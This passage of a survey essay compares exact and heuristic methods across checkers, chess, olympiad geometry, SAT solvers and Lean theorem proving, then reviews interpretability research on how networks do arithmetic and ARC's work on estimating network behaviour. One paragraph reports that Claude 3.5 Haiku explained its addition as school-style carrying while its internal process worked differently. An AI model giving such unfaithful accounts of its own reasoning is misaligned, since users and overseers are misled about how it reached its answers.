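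Missing knowledge is therefore the most serious of the three explanations. It is also the most likely to change, since language models can now draft statements in logic far faster than Lenat's staff could. If this works, a future Cyc might grow quickly, but its axioms would come from a learned heuristic. Someone would have to check them, and most everyday facts can't be checked by proof.

The builders' concessions are more informative than their failures. The planners at Stanford chose heuristic search over pure theorem proving, McCarthy and Reiter developed logics that allow tentative conclusions, and Lenat's team filled Cyc with default assumptions. They all believed in logic, but they allowed guesses because their systems could not otherwise do the job. However, almost none of them treated guessing as forbidden. They wanted useful programs and had little reason to accept slower ones, or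 ones that answered less often, for the sake of certainty. We therefore cannot tell from their choices how far a determined effort to avoid guessing could have gone.

People could read nearly all the guesses the logicians added. Their experience is therefore strong evidence against the strict ban and fairly strong evidence against a broad ban on unproved answers, but much weaker evidence against explicit rules of thumb. Cyc is the largest test of such rules, and its main difficulty was that people had to write so many of them.

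## Exact and heuristic methods compared on the same problems

Direct comparisons of exact and heuristic methods are better evidence of how far people can get without guessing than the history of logic-based AI is. Researchers have tested both kinds of method on the same problems in board games, competition geometry, satisfiability and formal mathematics.

### Checkers and chess

Checkers (draughts in Britain) has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. By 1996 a program called Chinook played it much better than any human. Chinook looked some way ahead and used rules of thumb to score the positions it reached, so it was not guaranteed to avoid losing. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007) reported that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and gave a strategy that never loses with either colour.

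They worked from both ends of the game. If only one piece is left, its owner has won. Every position with two pieces leads either to a one-piece position or to endless repetition, so a computer can work out its value too, and then go on to three pieces, four and so on. This part involved no guessing and produced a table of values for all 39 trillion positions with up to ten pieces.

A second program, which relied heavily on guesses, searched forwards from the opening until its lines of play reached positions in the table. It used Chinook's scores to decide which positions to examine next. At first it treated every position with a fairly good score as a win and every position with a fairly bad one as a loss, and completed an outline of the proof that way. It then repeatedly raised the threshold for these assumptions and filled in the gaps until only proven results counted. The finished proof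 therefore didn't depend on the accuracy of the scores, though a misleading one could waste weeks of computing.

The forward search examined roughly 10¹⁴ positions. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that a standard search without the table would need about 10²¹, even on very generous assumptions. The table accounts for much of this saving, so the guesses explain at most part of it.

The exact strategy may miss a win when the opponent makes a losing mistake, because the stored proof only has to show a draw and may not contain the winning reply. The proof also depends on years of computing without a significant error. The team checked its data carefully and argued that a stray mistake deep in the search would almost certainly not change the result. Schaeffer told the journalist Kenneth Chang that this was a computational proof, not a formal mathematical one.

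The number of possible positions in chess is roughly the square of the number in checkers, and nobody expects chess to be solved soon. A game starts with 32 pieces, and complete exact tables exist only for positions with seven or fewer, about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ in total. Lichess' *Op1* describes a partial table for eight pieces that fills 63 tebibytes. The table covers 1.3 per cent of the legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that come up in real games, and the complete set is "not on the horizon".

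Where the tables do apply, researchers can use them to count a learned player's mistakes. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection*, tested Leela Chess Zero, a program whose neural network learned chess from games it played against itself. They used about 20.7 million positions with three or four pieces in which a wrong move would throw away a win or a draw. Without any search, an early version of the network chose a wrong move in about 10 per cent of them, and a well-trained version did so in about 0.23 per cent. When the well-trained version guided a short search of 400 steps per move, it made 714 mistakes, or about one in 29,000 positions.

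The trained network on its own did worse on kinds of position that were rarer in the tables. With a queen against a rook, only 3.4 per cent of the test positions were draws, and the network misplayed 2 per cent of those, compared with 0.15 per cent of the wins. Learned rules can also fail in ways a person wouldn't expect. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero*, gave similar tests to the network inside Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. With a queen and a rook against a single pawn, it rarely misplayed a winning position, but in 87 per cent of the cases where it did, the pawn was under attack and a human player would normally have taken it. They ran Stockfish at a setting that caps its strength, which may explain some of these errors.

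For the rest of the game there is no exact method to compare with, so every program accepts moves that nobody has proved right. The useful comparison here is between two kinds of guess. Stockfish searches ahead by explicit rules and then scores the positions it reaches. For years it scored them with a formula that experts had written by hand from ideas such as king safety, and later with a small neural network. According to the program's documentation, Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases*, the formula was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, and the developers deleted it in August 2023. (On the Elo scale, which rates chess players, a lead of 250 points means an expected score of about 81 per cent, with draws counting as half.) This is fairly clean evidence against the hope that readable rules can replace learned ones, because the same search could use either.

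Adding the exact endgame tables to a modern Stockfish hardly helps it. According to *Useful data*, a page of the program's wiki, tables for up to six pieces added about 15 Elo points to old versions but only 2.7 to Stockfish 15. In *7 piece tablebase gain for Stockfish*, Uski relayed a test of 38,184 games in which the seven-piece tables added 1.8 points, raising the score from 50 to 50.26 per cent. A test of the six-piece tables in the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion* found a gain of 1.3 points, within the margin of error. These small gains don't show that exact results are useless to a learned player, because a participant in that thread wrote that the networks' training already included data from the tables.

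### Thirty geometry problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. In January 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced a test of 30 IMO geometry problems and AlphaGeometry, a program that combines a language model with a deductive engine. Several other teams have since tried the same problems. An average contestant would solve about 15 of them, an average silver medallist 22.9 and an average gold medallist 25.9.

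The deductive engine has a list of rules, such as "two lines perpendicular to the same line are parallel". It applies every rule to everything known about the figure, adds the conclusions, and repeats until nothing new appears. It also combines equations between angles and lengths. By itself, such an engine solves 15 problems.

The engine usually gets stuck because the figure lacks a point that the proof needs. Take a triangle ABC with a right angle at A, and let M be the midpoint of BC. We want to prove that M is equally far from A and B. Suppose the engine doesn't have this fact as a rule, but does have the rule that a line joining the midpoints of two sides is parallel to the third side. The figure contains only one midpoint, so the rule never applies.

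The proof is easy once we add N, the midpoint of AB. The line MN is parallel to AC, so it crosses AB at a right angle. Because it crosses at the midpoint, every point on it, including M, is equally far from A and B. But the engine's rules only relate objects that are already in the figure, so they can't produce N. Adding a new object such as N is called an auxiliary construction.

An engine could try every possible new point. A figure with ten points has 45 midpoints to choose from, and each new point creates more. There are over 100 billion ways to add six midpoints one after another, not counting reflections, intersections and circles.

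#### Algebra instead of new points

The Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-tsün published a method in the 1970s that avoids the difficulty by turning geometry into algebra. In the example, put A at (0, 0), B at (2b, 0), C at (0, 2c) and M at (x, y). Since M is the midpoint of BC, x − b = 0 and y − c = 0. The claim that M is equally far from A and B is

x² + y² = (x − 2b)² + y²

which simplifies to 4b(x − b) = 0. This follows at once from x − b = 0, and nobody had to think of N. In harder problems, Wu's method removes the variables one at a time from much larger polynomials. It also works out the special cases that the proof doesn't cover, such as a triangle squashed into a line.

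In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) found that earlier researchers had underestimated Wu's method. AlphaGeometry's developers had reported that it solved ten of the 30 problems. Sinha and colleagues used it to solve 15 on an ordinary laptop, 14 of them in under five seconds each. On the problems it failed, the laptop generally ran out of memory within five minutes, and they could not express four of the 30 in the software's input language.

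The algebraic method and the deductive engine succeed on different problems. Together, they solved 21 with a limit of five minutes per problem and no guessing in the search, slightly fewer than the average silver medallist. This is probably the most encouraging result in the field for anyone who favours the strict ban.

#### Where the new points come from

AlphaGeometry uses a language model trained on 100 million artificial examples to propose new points, and its engine then tries again with each proposal. Its developers announced 25 solutions. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of the published proofs is wrong, which leaves 24.

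They then replaced the language model with a much cruder method, adding points at random. With a faster deductive engine and thousands of attempts, this solved 25 problems. Finally they wrote rules for choosing points. Their program, HAGeo, calculates the coordinates of everything in a sample figure and looks for coincidences. For example, the three altitudes of a triangle ABC meet at a point H. The midpoint of AH lies on the circle through the midpoints of the triangle's sides, so if that circle is in the figure, the midpoint of AH becomes a candidate. Such a coincidence is often a clue to the proof, and HAGeo can try the point without first proving the coincidence. It adds up to six points per attempt, chosen partly at random, and solved 28 of the 30 problems without any neural network.

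| Method | Source of new points | Solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive engine alone | none | 15 |
| Wu's method alone | none needed | 15 |
| Both together | none | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | language model | 24 |
| Faster engine | random choice | 25 |
| HAGeo | hand-written rules and some random choice | 28 |

The table's comparison is unfair to the language model, which looks no better than chance there. The random method used HAGeo's engine, which is about 20 times as fast as AlphaGeometry's and can handle proofs in which two differently defined points turn out to be the same. A better test of the guesses compares random points with points chosen by hand-written rules on the same engine, as Duan and colleagues did on a harder set of 409 problems. With 2,048 attempts per problem, random points solved 204 and the rules solved 263. With four times as many attempts, random points solved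 218 and the rules 287. AlphaGeometry solved 177 with a roughly comparable number of attempts. So well-chosen rules that people can read made a large difference, and with a better engine they beat this particular network.

*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that this later learned system solves 84 per cent of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, against 54 per cent for the original AlphaGeometry. Duan and colleagues credit AlphaGeometry2 with solving all 30 problems on the shared test. It also has an improved engine, so its lead over HAGeo doesn't show how much the language models contribute.

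AlphaGeometry's false proof shows that an engine described as exact can still guess. At one step the engine, not the language model, took three points to lie on a line without having proved it. HAGeo's engine also reads some facts off the sample figure, such as that three given points are not on one line. Duan and colleagues had a former IMO gold medallist check HAGeo's proofs by hand.

### Guessing inside satisfiability solvers

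Although satisfiability is NP-complete, engineers routinely solve formulas with millions of variables. They mostly use conflict-driven clause learning, which mixes guessing and deduction more closely than the geometry programs do.

Suppose that if Ana works tomorrow, Ben and Cara must both work. Ben and Cara share a van, so they cannot both work. Dozens of other rules concern other drivers. The solver starts by guessing that Dev works. Nothing follows, so it also guesses that Ana works. Now the rules force both Ben and Cara to work, which is impossible. The solver traces the contradiction back to the guess about Ana alone, so it adds a new clause, "Ana doesn't work", and undoes both guesses.

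The new clause follows from the original rules by resolution, so it is true regardless of how the solver found it. The guess about Ana was wrong, but the clause learned from it holds permanently. Without that clause, the solver might repeat the guess about Ana after changing its guess about Dev, and again after every other change that doesn't affect her.

If the solver finds an assignment that satisfies every clause, the assignment is easy to check. If it instead reaches a contradiction with no guesses left to undo, the formula has no solution, and the list of learned clauses is a proof that a separate program can check. *AutoSAT* (2024) divides these solvers into a "propagate-and-learn framework", which differs little between solvers, and "a guessing part", which is the focus of much of the research on heuristics.

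The most important guess is which variable to set next. A common rule, called VSIDS, gives each variable a score that rises when the variable is involved in a contradiction and fades over time. The solver picks the variable with the highest score, so it favors variables involved in recent contradictions.

A solver has to pick some variable, so without the VSIDS rule it would have to choose at random. *Understanding VSIDS Branching Heuristics in Conflict-Driven Clause-Learning SAT Solvers* (2015) compared the two approaches. Large formulas often consist of clusters of closely connected variables, and VSIDS stayed within a few clusters much more than random choice did. This helps because clauses learned about one part of a problem are most useful while the solver is still working on that part.

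A milder experiment shows how much a solver's speed depends on luck. *Revisiting Restarts of CDCL* (2024) ran the winner of the 2021 SAT Competition's main track 100 times on each formula, scrambling the order in which it first considered the variables. On a third of the formulas with solutions, at least one order made the solver at least 32 times as fast. At least one order also let it solve each of 33 formulas with solutions that the original solver had failed to solve. On most formulas without solutions, the best and worst orders changed the time by less than a factor of four.

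The difference makes sense because a lucky guess can lead straight to a solution, while showing that a formula has no solution still takes a whole proof. The speed-ups are also of limited use, since nobody knows beforehand which of the 100 orders will produce them. The experiment probably understates how much a good rule helps, because it scrambles only the starting order, and the scores soon adapt to the contradictions the solver meets.

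A solver also has to guess which learned clauses will be useful, because it learns far more than it can practically keep. *Rethinking Clause Management for CDCL SAT Solvers* (2026) changed only the rule for making this guess. On formulas from arithmetic circuits, the change cut the average time score of Kissat, a leading solver, by about 40 per cent (the score counts each failure as twice the time limit). It nearly doubled the number of formulas that an older solver, MiniSat, could solve. On the mixed formulas of the 2022 competition, Kissat's score improved by only 4.7 per cent. A poor rule for keeping clauses or choosing variables only makes the solver slower, but the best rule for choosing variables also varies from one family of formulas to another, according to *Branching Strategy Selection Approach Based on Vivification Ratio* (2021).

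### Proving theorems in Lean

In theorem proving, researchers have built both classical and learned systems that produce proofs the Lean checker can accept or reject. A common benchmark is miniF2F, whose 244 test problems come from school-level competitions, including the IMO.

Classical provers have improved a good deal. An early Lean search program solved 18 per cent of these problems, and a recent one called grind solves 32.4 per cent. *Symbolic Search Is Not Exhausted* (Xu, 2026) reports 50 per cent for ViaLean, a prover with no learned component. ViaLean stores every intermediate goal it reaches, so it doesn't repeat work when two lines of argument lead to the same goal. It also alternates between kinds of step, such as rewriting an expression or looking for a contradiction, so that a kind that can be applied in hundreds of ways doesn't crowd out one that can be applied in two. Alternating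 is itself a rule of thumb, so ViaLean also relies on heuristic guessing, though in a form that anyone can read.

Learned provers do much better when allowed many attempts. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) lists 88.9 per cent for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 90.2 per cent for Goedel-Prover-V2, a much smaller model. Each had up to 8,192 attempts per problem, and a problem counts as solved if Lean accepts any of them. ViaLean had one run, but that run includes a long search, so the number of attempts is a poor measure of the work involved. An earlier learned prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, matched ViaLean's 50 per cent with 32 attempts. The scores may also come from slightly different versions of the test, because *Pythagoras-Prover* uses a release that corrects several faulty problem statements. None of this seems likely to explain a gap of 40 percentage points.

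Results on school problems can be a poor guide to results on harder ones. Goedel-Prover-SFT, another early learned system, solved 57.6 per cent of miniF2F but only seven of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, which come from a university competition. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reproduces the PutnamBench ranking from January 2026, in which Aleph Prover, a learned system, came first. It solved 668 problems at an average cost of $68 each, with a limit of $1,400, and 500 problems with a limit of $100. The extra money mostly pays for more guesses, which Lean checks and rejects if they are wrong.

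Classical provers look stronger when a person has already done part of the guessing by choosing which earlier theorems to use. In *Hammering with Vampire in Lean*, Bodingbauer and Kovács (2026) connected Lean to Vampire, a well-established prover based on logic, and tested it on 196,083 theorems from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. For each theorem, they gave Vampire the earlier theorems used in the original human proof. With ten seconds per theorem, Vampire proved 96,289, or 49 per cent. Vampire and five other classical tools together proved 64 per cent.

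That is a remarkable amount of real mathematics for ten seconds each. But people had already chosen the handful of useful results for each proof, which is often the hard part with a library of this size. Bodingbauer and Kovács say they did not test the ability to make this choice. The classical tools could also use some facts that Mathlib marks for automatic use, and occasionally an earlier theorem was nearly the same as the target.

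Learned systems can also find correct proofs without a formal checker, at least at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that at the 2024 IMO, two Google systems that relied on formal checking together finished one point short of a gold medal. A year later, experimental models from Google and OpenAI reached gold level with proofs written in ordinary language, earning full marks on five of the six problems. These proofs came without a guarantee of correctness, so somebody had to read and check them.

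### How far the results reach

Some methods did well without guessing. The endgame tables are perfect, and Wu's method with a deductive engine comes close to a silver medallist. Both are valuable where they work, but they fail abruptly when the table becomes too large to store or the polynomials fill the computer's memory. The exact systems that go furthest guess where to search. This counts against a strict ban on guessing, even in mathematics and games, where a system can assume its premises are true.

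The ban on unproved answers works much better. The checkers proof, the satisfiability solvers and the Lean provers all follow it, as do the geometry programs apart from errors in their engines, and it seems to have limited them little. But it would severely limit programs in full chess, where those that accept good guesses beat every human. In most positions nobody can prove which move is best. A player has a few minutes for each move and loses if the clock runs out, so a program that had to abstain whenever it lacked a proof would lose on time.

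It is less clear whether the guesses have to be learned. Hand-written rules, helped by a faster engine, beat one neural network at geometry, but they lost clearly in chess, and classical provers are well behind on miniF2F. The geometry result took nearly two years of further work by people who knew what AlphaGeometry had achieved, so explicit methods may sometimes catch up once a learned system has succeeded.

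All these problems also come with complete rules and an agreed way to recognise a right answer. Putting a problem into that form can take a lot of work, which the scores don't include. When Duan and colleagues used a language model to translate olympiad problems into their program's geometric language, fewer than 20 per cent were translated automatically and passed a numerical check, even though they were short, carefully worded questions about points, lines and circles. People had to correct the rest by hand, and they dropped the problems that the language could not express. A dispatcher who wants to know whether customers would rather have their parcels early or all together has no such language or checker to use.

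## Whether learned heuristics can be replaced by explicit procedures

HAGeo's hand-written rules beat a trained network at geometry, but people needed a long time to find them. It might be quicker to examine a network that already does the job and work out what it has learned. If the network has learned a compact exact method, engineers could copy that method into an ordinary program and discard the network, but thousands of rules of thumb would still be guesses after they were written out.

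### How language models add and subtract

Arithmetic is a good test case because it has a well-known exact method. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models answer short problems such as "226 − 68 =". The models had from about 6 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

The researchers first looked for the components of a model that matter for arithmetic. They gave the model 226 − 68, but replaced one component's values with those it had produced for another problem, such as 21 + 17. If this made the model less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38, they counted the component as important. In the model they examined most closely, these components accounted for 96 per cent of its performance on problems it could solve.

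They then repeated the test on single neurons, each of which computes one number. In the layers that produce the answer, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough. Many of these responded to a simple pattern. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when one of the two numbers in the problem fell within a certain range. Each neuron whose pattern fits adds a little to the score of 158, which ends up highest even though no single neuron picks it out. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

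They sorted 91 per cent of the most important neurons into such types. The fit was fairly loose, because a neuron was assigned to a type if a little over 60 per cent of its responses matched the expected ones.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a tidier method of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The researchers trained a more readable network to imitate the model's inner layers, used it to map which internal features led to an answer, and checked the map by changing those features in the original model. When the model added 36 and 59, one process estimated the total at around 92, while a parallel process used the final digits, 6 and 9, to calculate the exact last digit, 5. Combining the two results gave 95.

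This works because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the rough process narrows the total to between 88 and 97, and the last digit is 5, the total must be 95. If the estimate is too far out, the answer will probably be wrong by ten.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. They had found no such process inside it, so anyone who wants to write down a model's actual procedure can't rely on the model's own explanation. They also reported that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

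Researchers disagree about how messy this arithmetic is. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), examined three models, including two that Nikankin and colleagues had studied. They concluded that the models represent each number as a point on a spiral, which records both its size and its remainders (such as its last digit, the remainder after division by ten), and add numbers by rotating along it. The two accounts may partly describe the same thing. A neuron that responds to totals ending in 5 looks like a rule of thumb by itself, but it could be part of a rotation. Nikankin and colleagues thought wave-like features of this sort, which others had already reported, were part of a more complicated mechanism.

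All this work concerns fairly small or old models that answer in one step. A current model that writes out a long multiplication line by line follows an explicit procedure in its output, although heuristics may still produce each line.

### A network that learned an exact method

Training can produce an exact method under the right conditions. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113, which means that totals start again from 0 after 112. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. At first the network memorised these and got the others wrong, but after much longer training it got the others right as well.

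The method it had learned works like a clock face with 113 marks. Turning the hand by a marks and then by b marks brings it to the right total, including any wrapping round. To score a possible answer c, the network in effect turns the hand back by c marks and measures how close it is to the top:

score(c) = cos(2π(a + b − c) / 113)

The score is 1 if c is right and lower for every other c. With a single clock, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998, almost as high as the right one. The network therefore used five clocks whose hands move at different speeds, and added up the scores. A wrong answer may score close to 1 on one clock, but not on all five. When the researchers removed everything unrelated to these clocks, the network worked as well as before.

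School trigonometry is enough to prove that this formula favours the right answer. But the task has an unusually neat structure, and the network did nothing else. The training also penalised large weights, which probably helped the compact method replace the memorised answers. A language model has to learn arithmetic alongside everything else, and nothing in its training specifically rewards an exact method over a set of rules that are nearly always right.

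### Right on average or right every time

*Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models still make mistakes on easy reasoning problems because training rewards them for being right on average over examples like those they have seen. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, want the field to aim for exact learning, which requires a learner to be right on every valid input. The computer scientist Dana Angluin introduced this standard in the 1980s.

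One of their examples shows how much these standards differ. A learner sees pairs of numbers, each written with 50 binary digits, and has to work out the rule that labels each pair "yes" or "no". The rule might be "the first number is at least as large as the second" or "the first number is strictly larger". These rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens in about one random pair in 10¹⁵. Until the learner sees such a pair, both rules fit all its data.

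György and colleagues prove that if two rules disagree on a random input with probability p, any learner with fewer than 1/(2p) random examples has at least a one-in-four chance of failing on at least one of the rules. In this case, that threshold is about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ examples. But a learner that picks the wrong rule is still correct on almost all random inputs.

This matters mainly because real inputs often aren't random. A shop that offers free delivery on orders of at least £50 will get many orders for exactly £50, because customers add items until they qualify. A model that had learned the rule as "more than £50" from random totals would keep getting these orders wrong.

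A learner could avoid the problem if it were biased towards "at least as large" from the start, but standard learners have no such bias. Swapping the two numbers and also swapping "yes" and "no" turns the rule "at least as large" into "strictly larger", so a learner that treats both numbers alike and both labels alike doesn't favour either rule. György and colleagues show that this applies to simple neural networks trained in the usual way, and say that a similar result holds for transformers, the networks behind language models.

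Well-chosen examples help a great deal. For one standard type of learner, 202 are always enough to teach a rule of this kind about 100 binary digits. However, whoever chooses the examples must already know the rule, and examples that suit one learner may not suit another. In simulations, ordinary training was very slow to reach the exact rule even from good examples. György and colleagues also cite work by Guy Van den Broeck in which a transformer's weights start out solving a logic problem exactly, but training on more examples of the same problem can make the solution inexact.

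Some researchers want a learned system that handles language flexibly and reasons without error. They don't want to return to hand-written logic, which they think copes badly with ordinary language. Someone who knows that all buildings have windows will assume that a particular house has windows, but a logic program also needs the premise that a house is a building. The researchers limit their goal to questions with clear rules, and accept that it is impossible for tasks such as recognising images, where only examples define the right answer.

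For arithmetic, a simpler solution is to let the model use a calculator. The model then only has to recognise when a question calls for arithmetic and enter the right numbers. It can still get this step wrong, and nobody has an exact rule for it.

### Copying the program out

When a small network has learned an exact method, a computer can sometimes extract it without human help. In *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), Eric Michaud, Isaac Liao and colleagues trained networks on 62 simple tasks. Each network read its input one item at a time and carried a few numbers forward as a memory. Their program, MIPS, tried to rewrite this memory in whole numbers or yes-or-no values. It then recorded how the memory and the output changed with each input, and searched for a short formula that fitted the record.

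For example, a network that adds two binary numbers from right to left only has to store the carry, so each step depends on three binary digits, one from each number and the carry. A table of the eight possible combinations reduces to two rules: write 1 if an odd number of the three digits are 1, and carry 1 if at least two of them are. These rules form a complete program for adding numbers of any length, so they can replace the network.

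MIPS found working programs for 32 of the 62 tasks. The language model GPT-4 solved 30 when asked to write the programs directly. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 did not.

So full replacement is possible, but a competent programmer could have handled these tasks without a network. The method would be far more valuable for tasks that nobody can program, such as recognising a blocked road in a photograph, but we have no particular reason to expect that a short formula exists for those.

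### Proving how accurate a network is

If engineers can't replace a network, they might keep it and prove something about its performance. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers trained to output the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The simplest proof is to run the network on all of them and count the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but a language model has far too many possible inputs to check this way.

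A shorter proof has to use knowledge of how the network works. These networks attend most to the largest number in the list and copy it to the output. A proof can therefore be built by calculating how much attention a smaller number could draw away from a larger one, then combining these results without checking every list. One kind of proof covers combinations of three numbers, of which there are only 64³, or 262,144. It establishes a minimum accuracy for the network, though the true accuracy may be higher.

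The researchers tried 102 ways of constructing proofs on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, but proofs based on a more faithful understanding of the network gave stronger ones. The main obstacle was noise, the many small, irregular deviations of a trained network's weights from a clean pattern. A short proof can't examine every deviation, so it has to assume the worst case for them.

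Suppose a calculation includes 100 deviations of size 0.01, each positive or negative. Their total has size 1 if they all have the same sign, but is usually around 0.1 if the signs are random and independent. A proof that doesn't check the signs has to allow for a total of 1, and in a network with many layers these allowances build up until the guarantee is useless. Similarly loose worst-case bounds limit the formal verification of larger networks.

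### Estimating what nobody can prove

In the example with 100 deviations, most people would estimate the total at around 0.1, even though they couldn't prove it. Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to turn such judgements into a method. ARC uses the term "heuristic argument" for an explicit derivation of an estimate that is not presented as a proof and that people can revise when they notice something new. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), by Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, describes the main principle, which is to treat quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise, and then to correct the estimate.

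Mathematicians already reason this way about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near n is prime with probability about 1/ln n, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, that is about one in 14. If n and n + 2 were prime independently, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln n)². Adding this up over all numbers below a million gives an estimated 6,247 pairs.

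But n and n + 2 are related, since either both are odd or both are even. If they were independent, both would be odd a quarter of the time. They are both odd half the time, so the estimate should double. Similarly, if they were independent, neither would be a multiple of 3 in (2/3)², or 4/9, of cases. This actually happens in only 1/3 of cases, when n leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 3, so the estimate should also be multiplied by 3/4. Every larger prime leads to a smaller correction.

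| Considered so far | Estimated pairs below 1,000,000 |
|---|---|
| Independence only | 6,247 |
| Multiples of 2 | 12,494 |
| Multiples of 3 | 9,370 |
| Multiples of 5 | 8,785 |
| Multiples of 7 | 8,541 |
| Multiples of all primes | 8,248 |
| Actual number | 8,169 |

The final estimate is within 1 per cent of the true number, although nobody has even proved that there are infinitely many twin primes. The table also shows the risk of stopping early, because the first correction moved the estimate from well below the true number to well above it. A new fact can overturn a reasonable conclusion, as with the default rule that birds fly. This method derives its estimate from the structure of the problem, unlike logical induction, which learns from a record of proved claims.

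### Reading a network's behaviour from its weights

ARC wants to do the same for neural networks, by working out from the weights how a network will behave on average. The usual method is sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. Sampling is simple and reliable, but it is nearly useless for rare disasters. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a disaster that happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the disaster has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, and sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to detect it. Someone who knew from the network's structure that the conditions were independent could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

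ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. ARC has no formal definition of the term, but it illustrates the difference with a network that outputs 1 on the first 100 inputs tried. Sampling would suggest that the average output is about 1. A mechanistic estimator that initially expected an average of 0 would include the 100 known outputs but keep its estimate for all other inputs at 0 because, as in Hume's argument about induction, the observed outputs alone give it no reason to expect the same from the rest. To reach the right answer, the estimator needs an explanation of why the output is always 1.

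ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the list of its weights, that lets a mechanistic estimator do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. An explanation could satisfy this trivially by containing the answer, so ARC requires it to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network. The conjecture is bold because, if it is true, somebody could predict how often one chess network will beat another without having them play a game.

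#### Networks with random weights

ARC began with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks where every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. They set the weights at random and estimated the average output for random inputs.

A neuron's average output is easy to calculate in the first layer. Suppose a neuron computes z = 3x₁ + 4x₂ and outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then z follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. We can then calculate the neuron's average output without running the network. It is exactly 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Estimating it by averaging the outputs for 10,000 random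 inputs would typically give an error of about 0.03.

A neuron in the next layer adds up many such outputs. Because the outputs are only loosely related, their sum again roughly follows a bell curve, so the calculation can continue layer by layer. It is no longer exact, because the outputs are still slightly related and the curve is not quite a bell curve. Wu and colleagues therefore also track cumulants, numbers that describe how quantities vary together and how far they depart from a bell curve. Tracking more cumulants takes longer but usually makes the estimate more accurate if the layers are wide enough.

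For a fixed number of layers, they proved that their method beats sampling once the layers are wide enough, although the proof covers only certain kinds of neuron. In experiments with 256 neurons per layer, the method was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. It also estimated the probabilities of rare events, at around one in 570,000, with a typical error of less than 30 per cent. This took about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs, which would almost certainly have missed such an event.

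The advantage shrinks as networks get deeper. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously tried to optimise the code.

To find something better, ARC and the company AIcrowd launched a public contest in May 2026, with $100,000 in prizes. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* describes networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons in the first phase and 16 layers of 1,024 in the second, which was due to close on 17 October 2026. Contestants may use sampling, so the contest also tests ARC's expectation that the best methods will avoid it. The first phase didn't settle this publicly. A participant's survey, *A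 technique census of Phase 1*, mentions an entrant who went through 1,405 graded submissions and found that 864 scored better than their own, nearly all of them undocumented.

#### Networks that have learned something

Networks with random weights can't do anything useful, and progress on trained networks has been much slower. The method for random networks starts from bell curves and tracks the simplest departures from them, but training can make a more complicated departure matter most. ARC compares its results so far to the first step of a proof by induction, because every network starts with random weights and the remaining task is to update the estimate after each step of training.

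ARC has had partial success. In a talk, *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton explains that methods which use a model's internals estimate the chance of rare outputs better than plain sampling does. In 2025 ARC also reported substantial progress, but no complete solution, on networks with two layers of weights where only the second layer has been trained.

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) studies extremely small networks trained on simple tasks to see how hard it is to understand a network fully. The main task is to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest network discussed has ten parameters and reads lists of two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. The analysis shows that it compares the numbers after multiplying each by a factor that depends on their signs and relative sizes. In the cases that matter most, the two factors differ by about one part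 in 2,000, so the network is wrong only when the numbers are almost equal. The error rate calculated from this is about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

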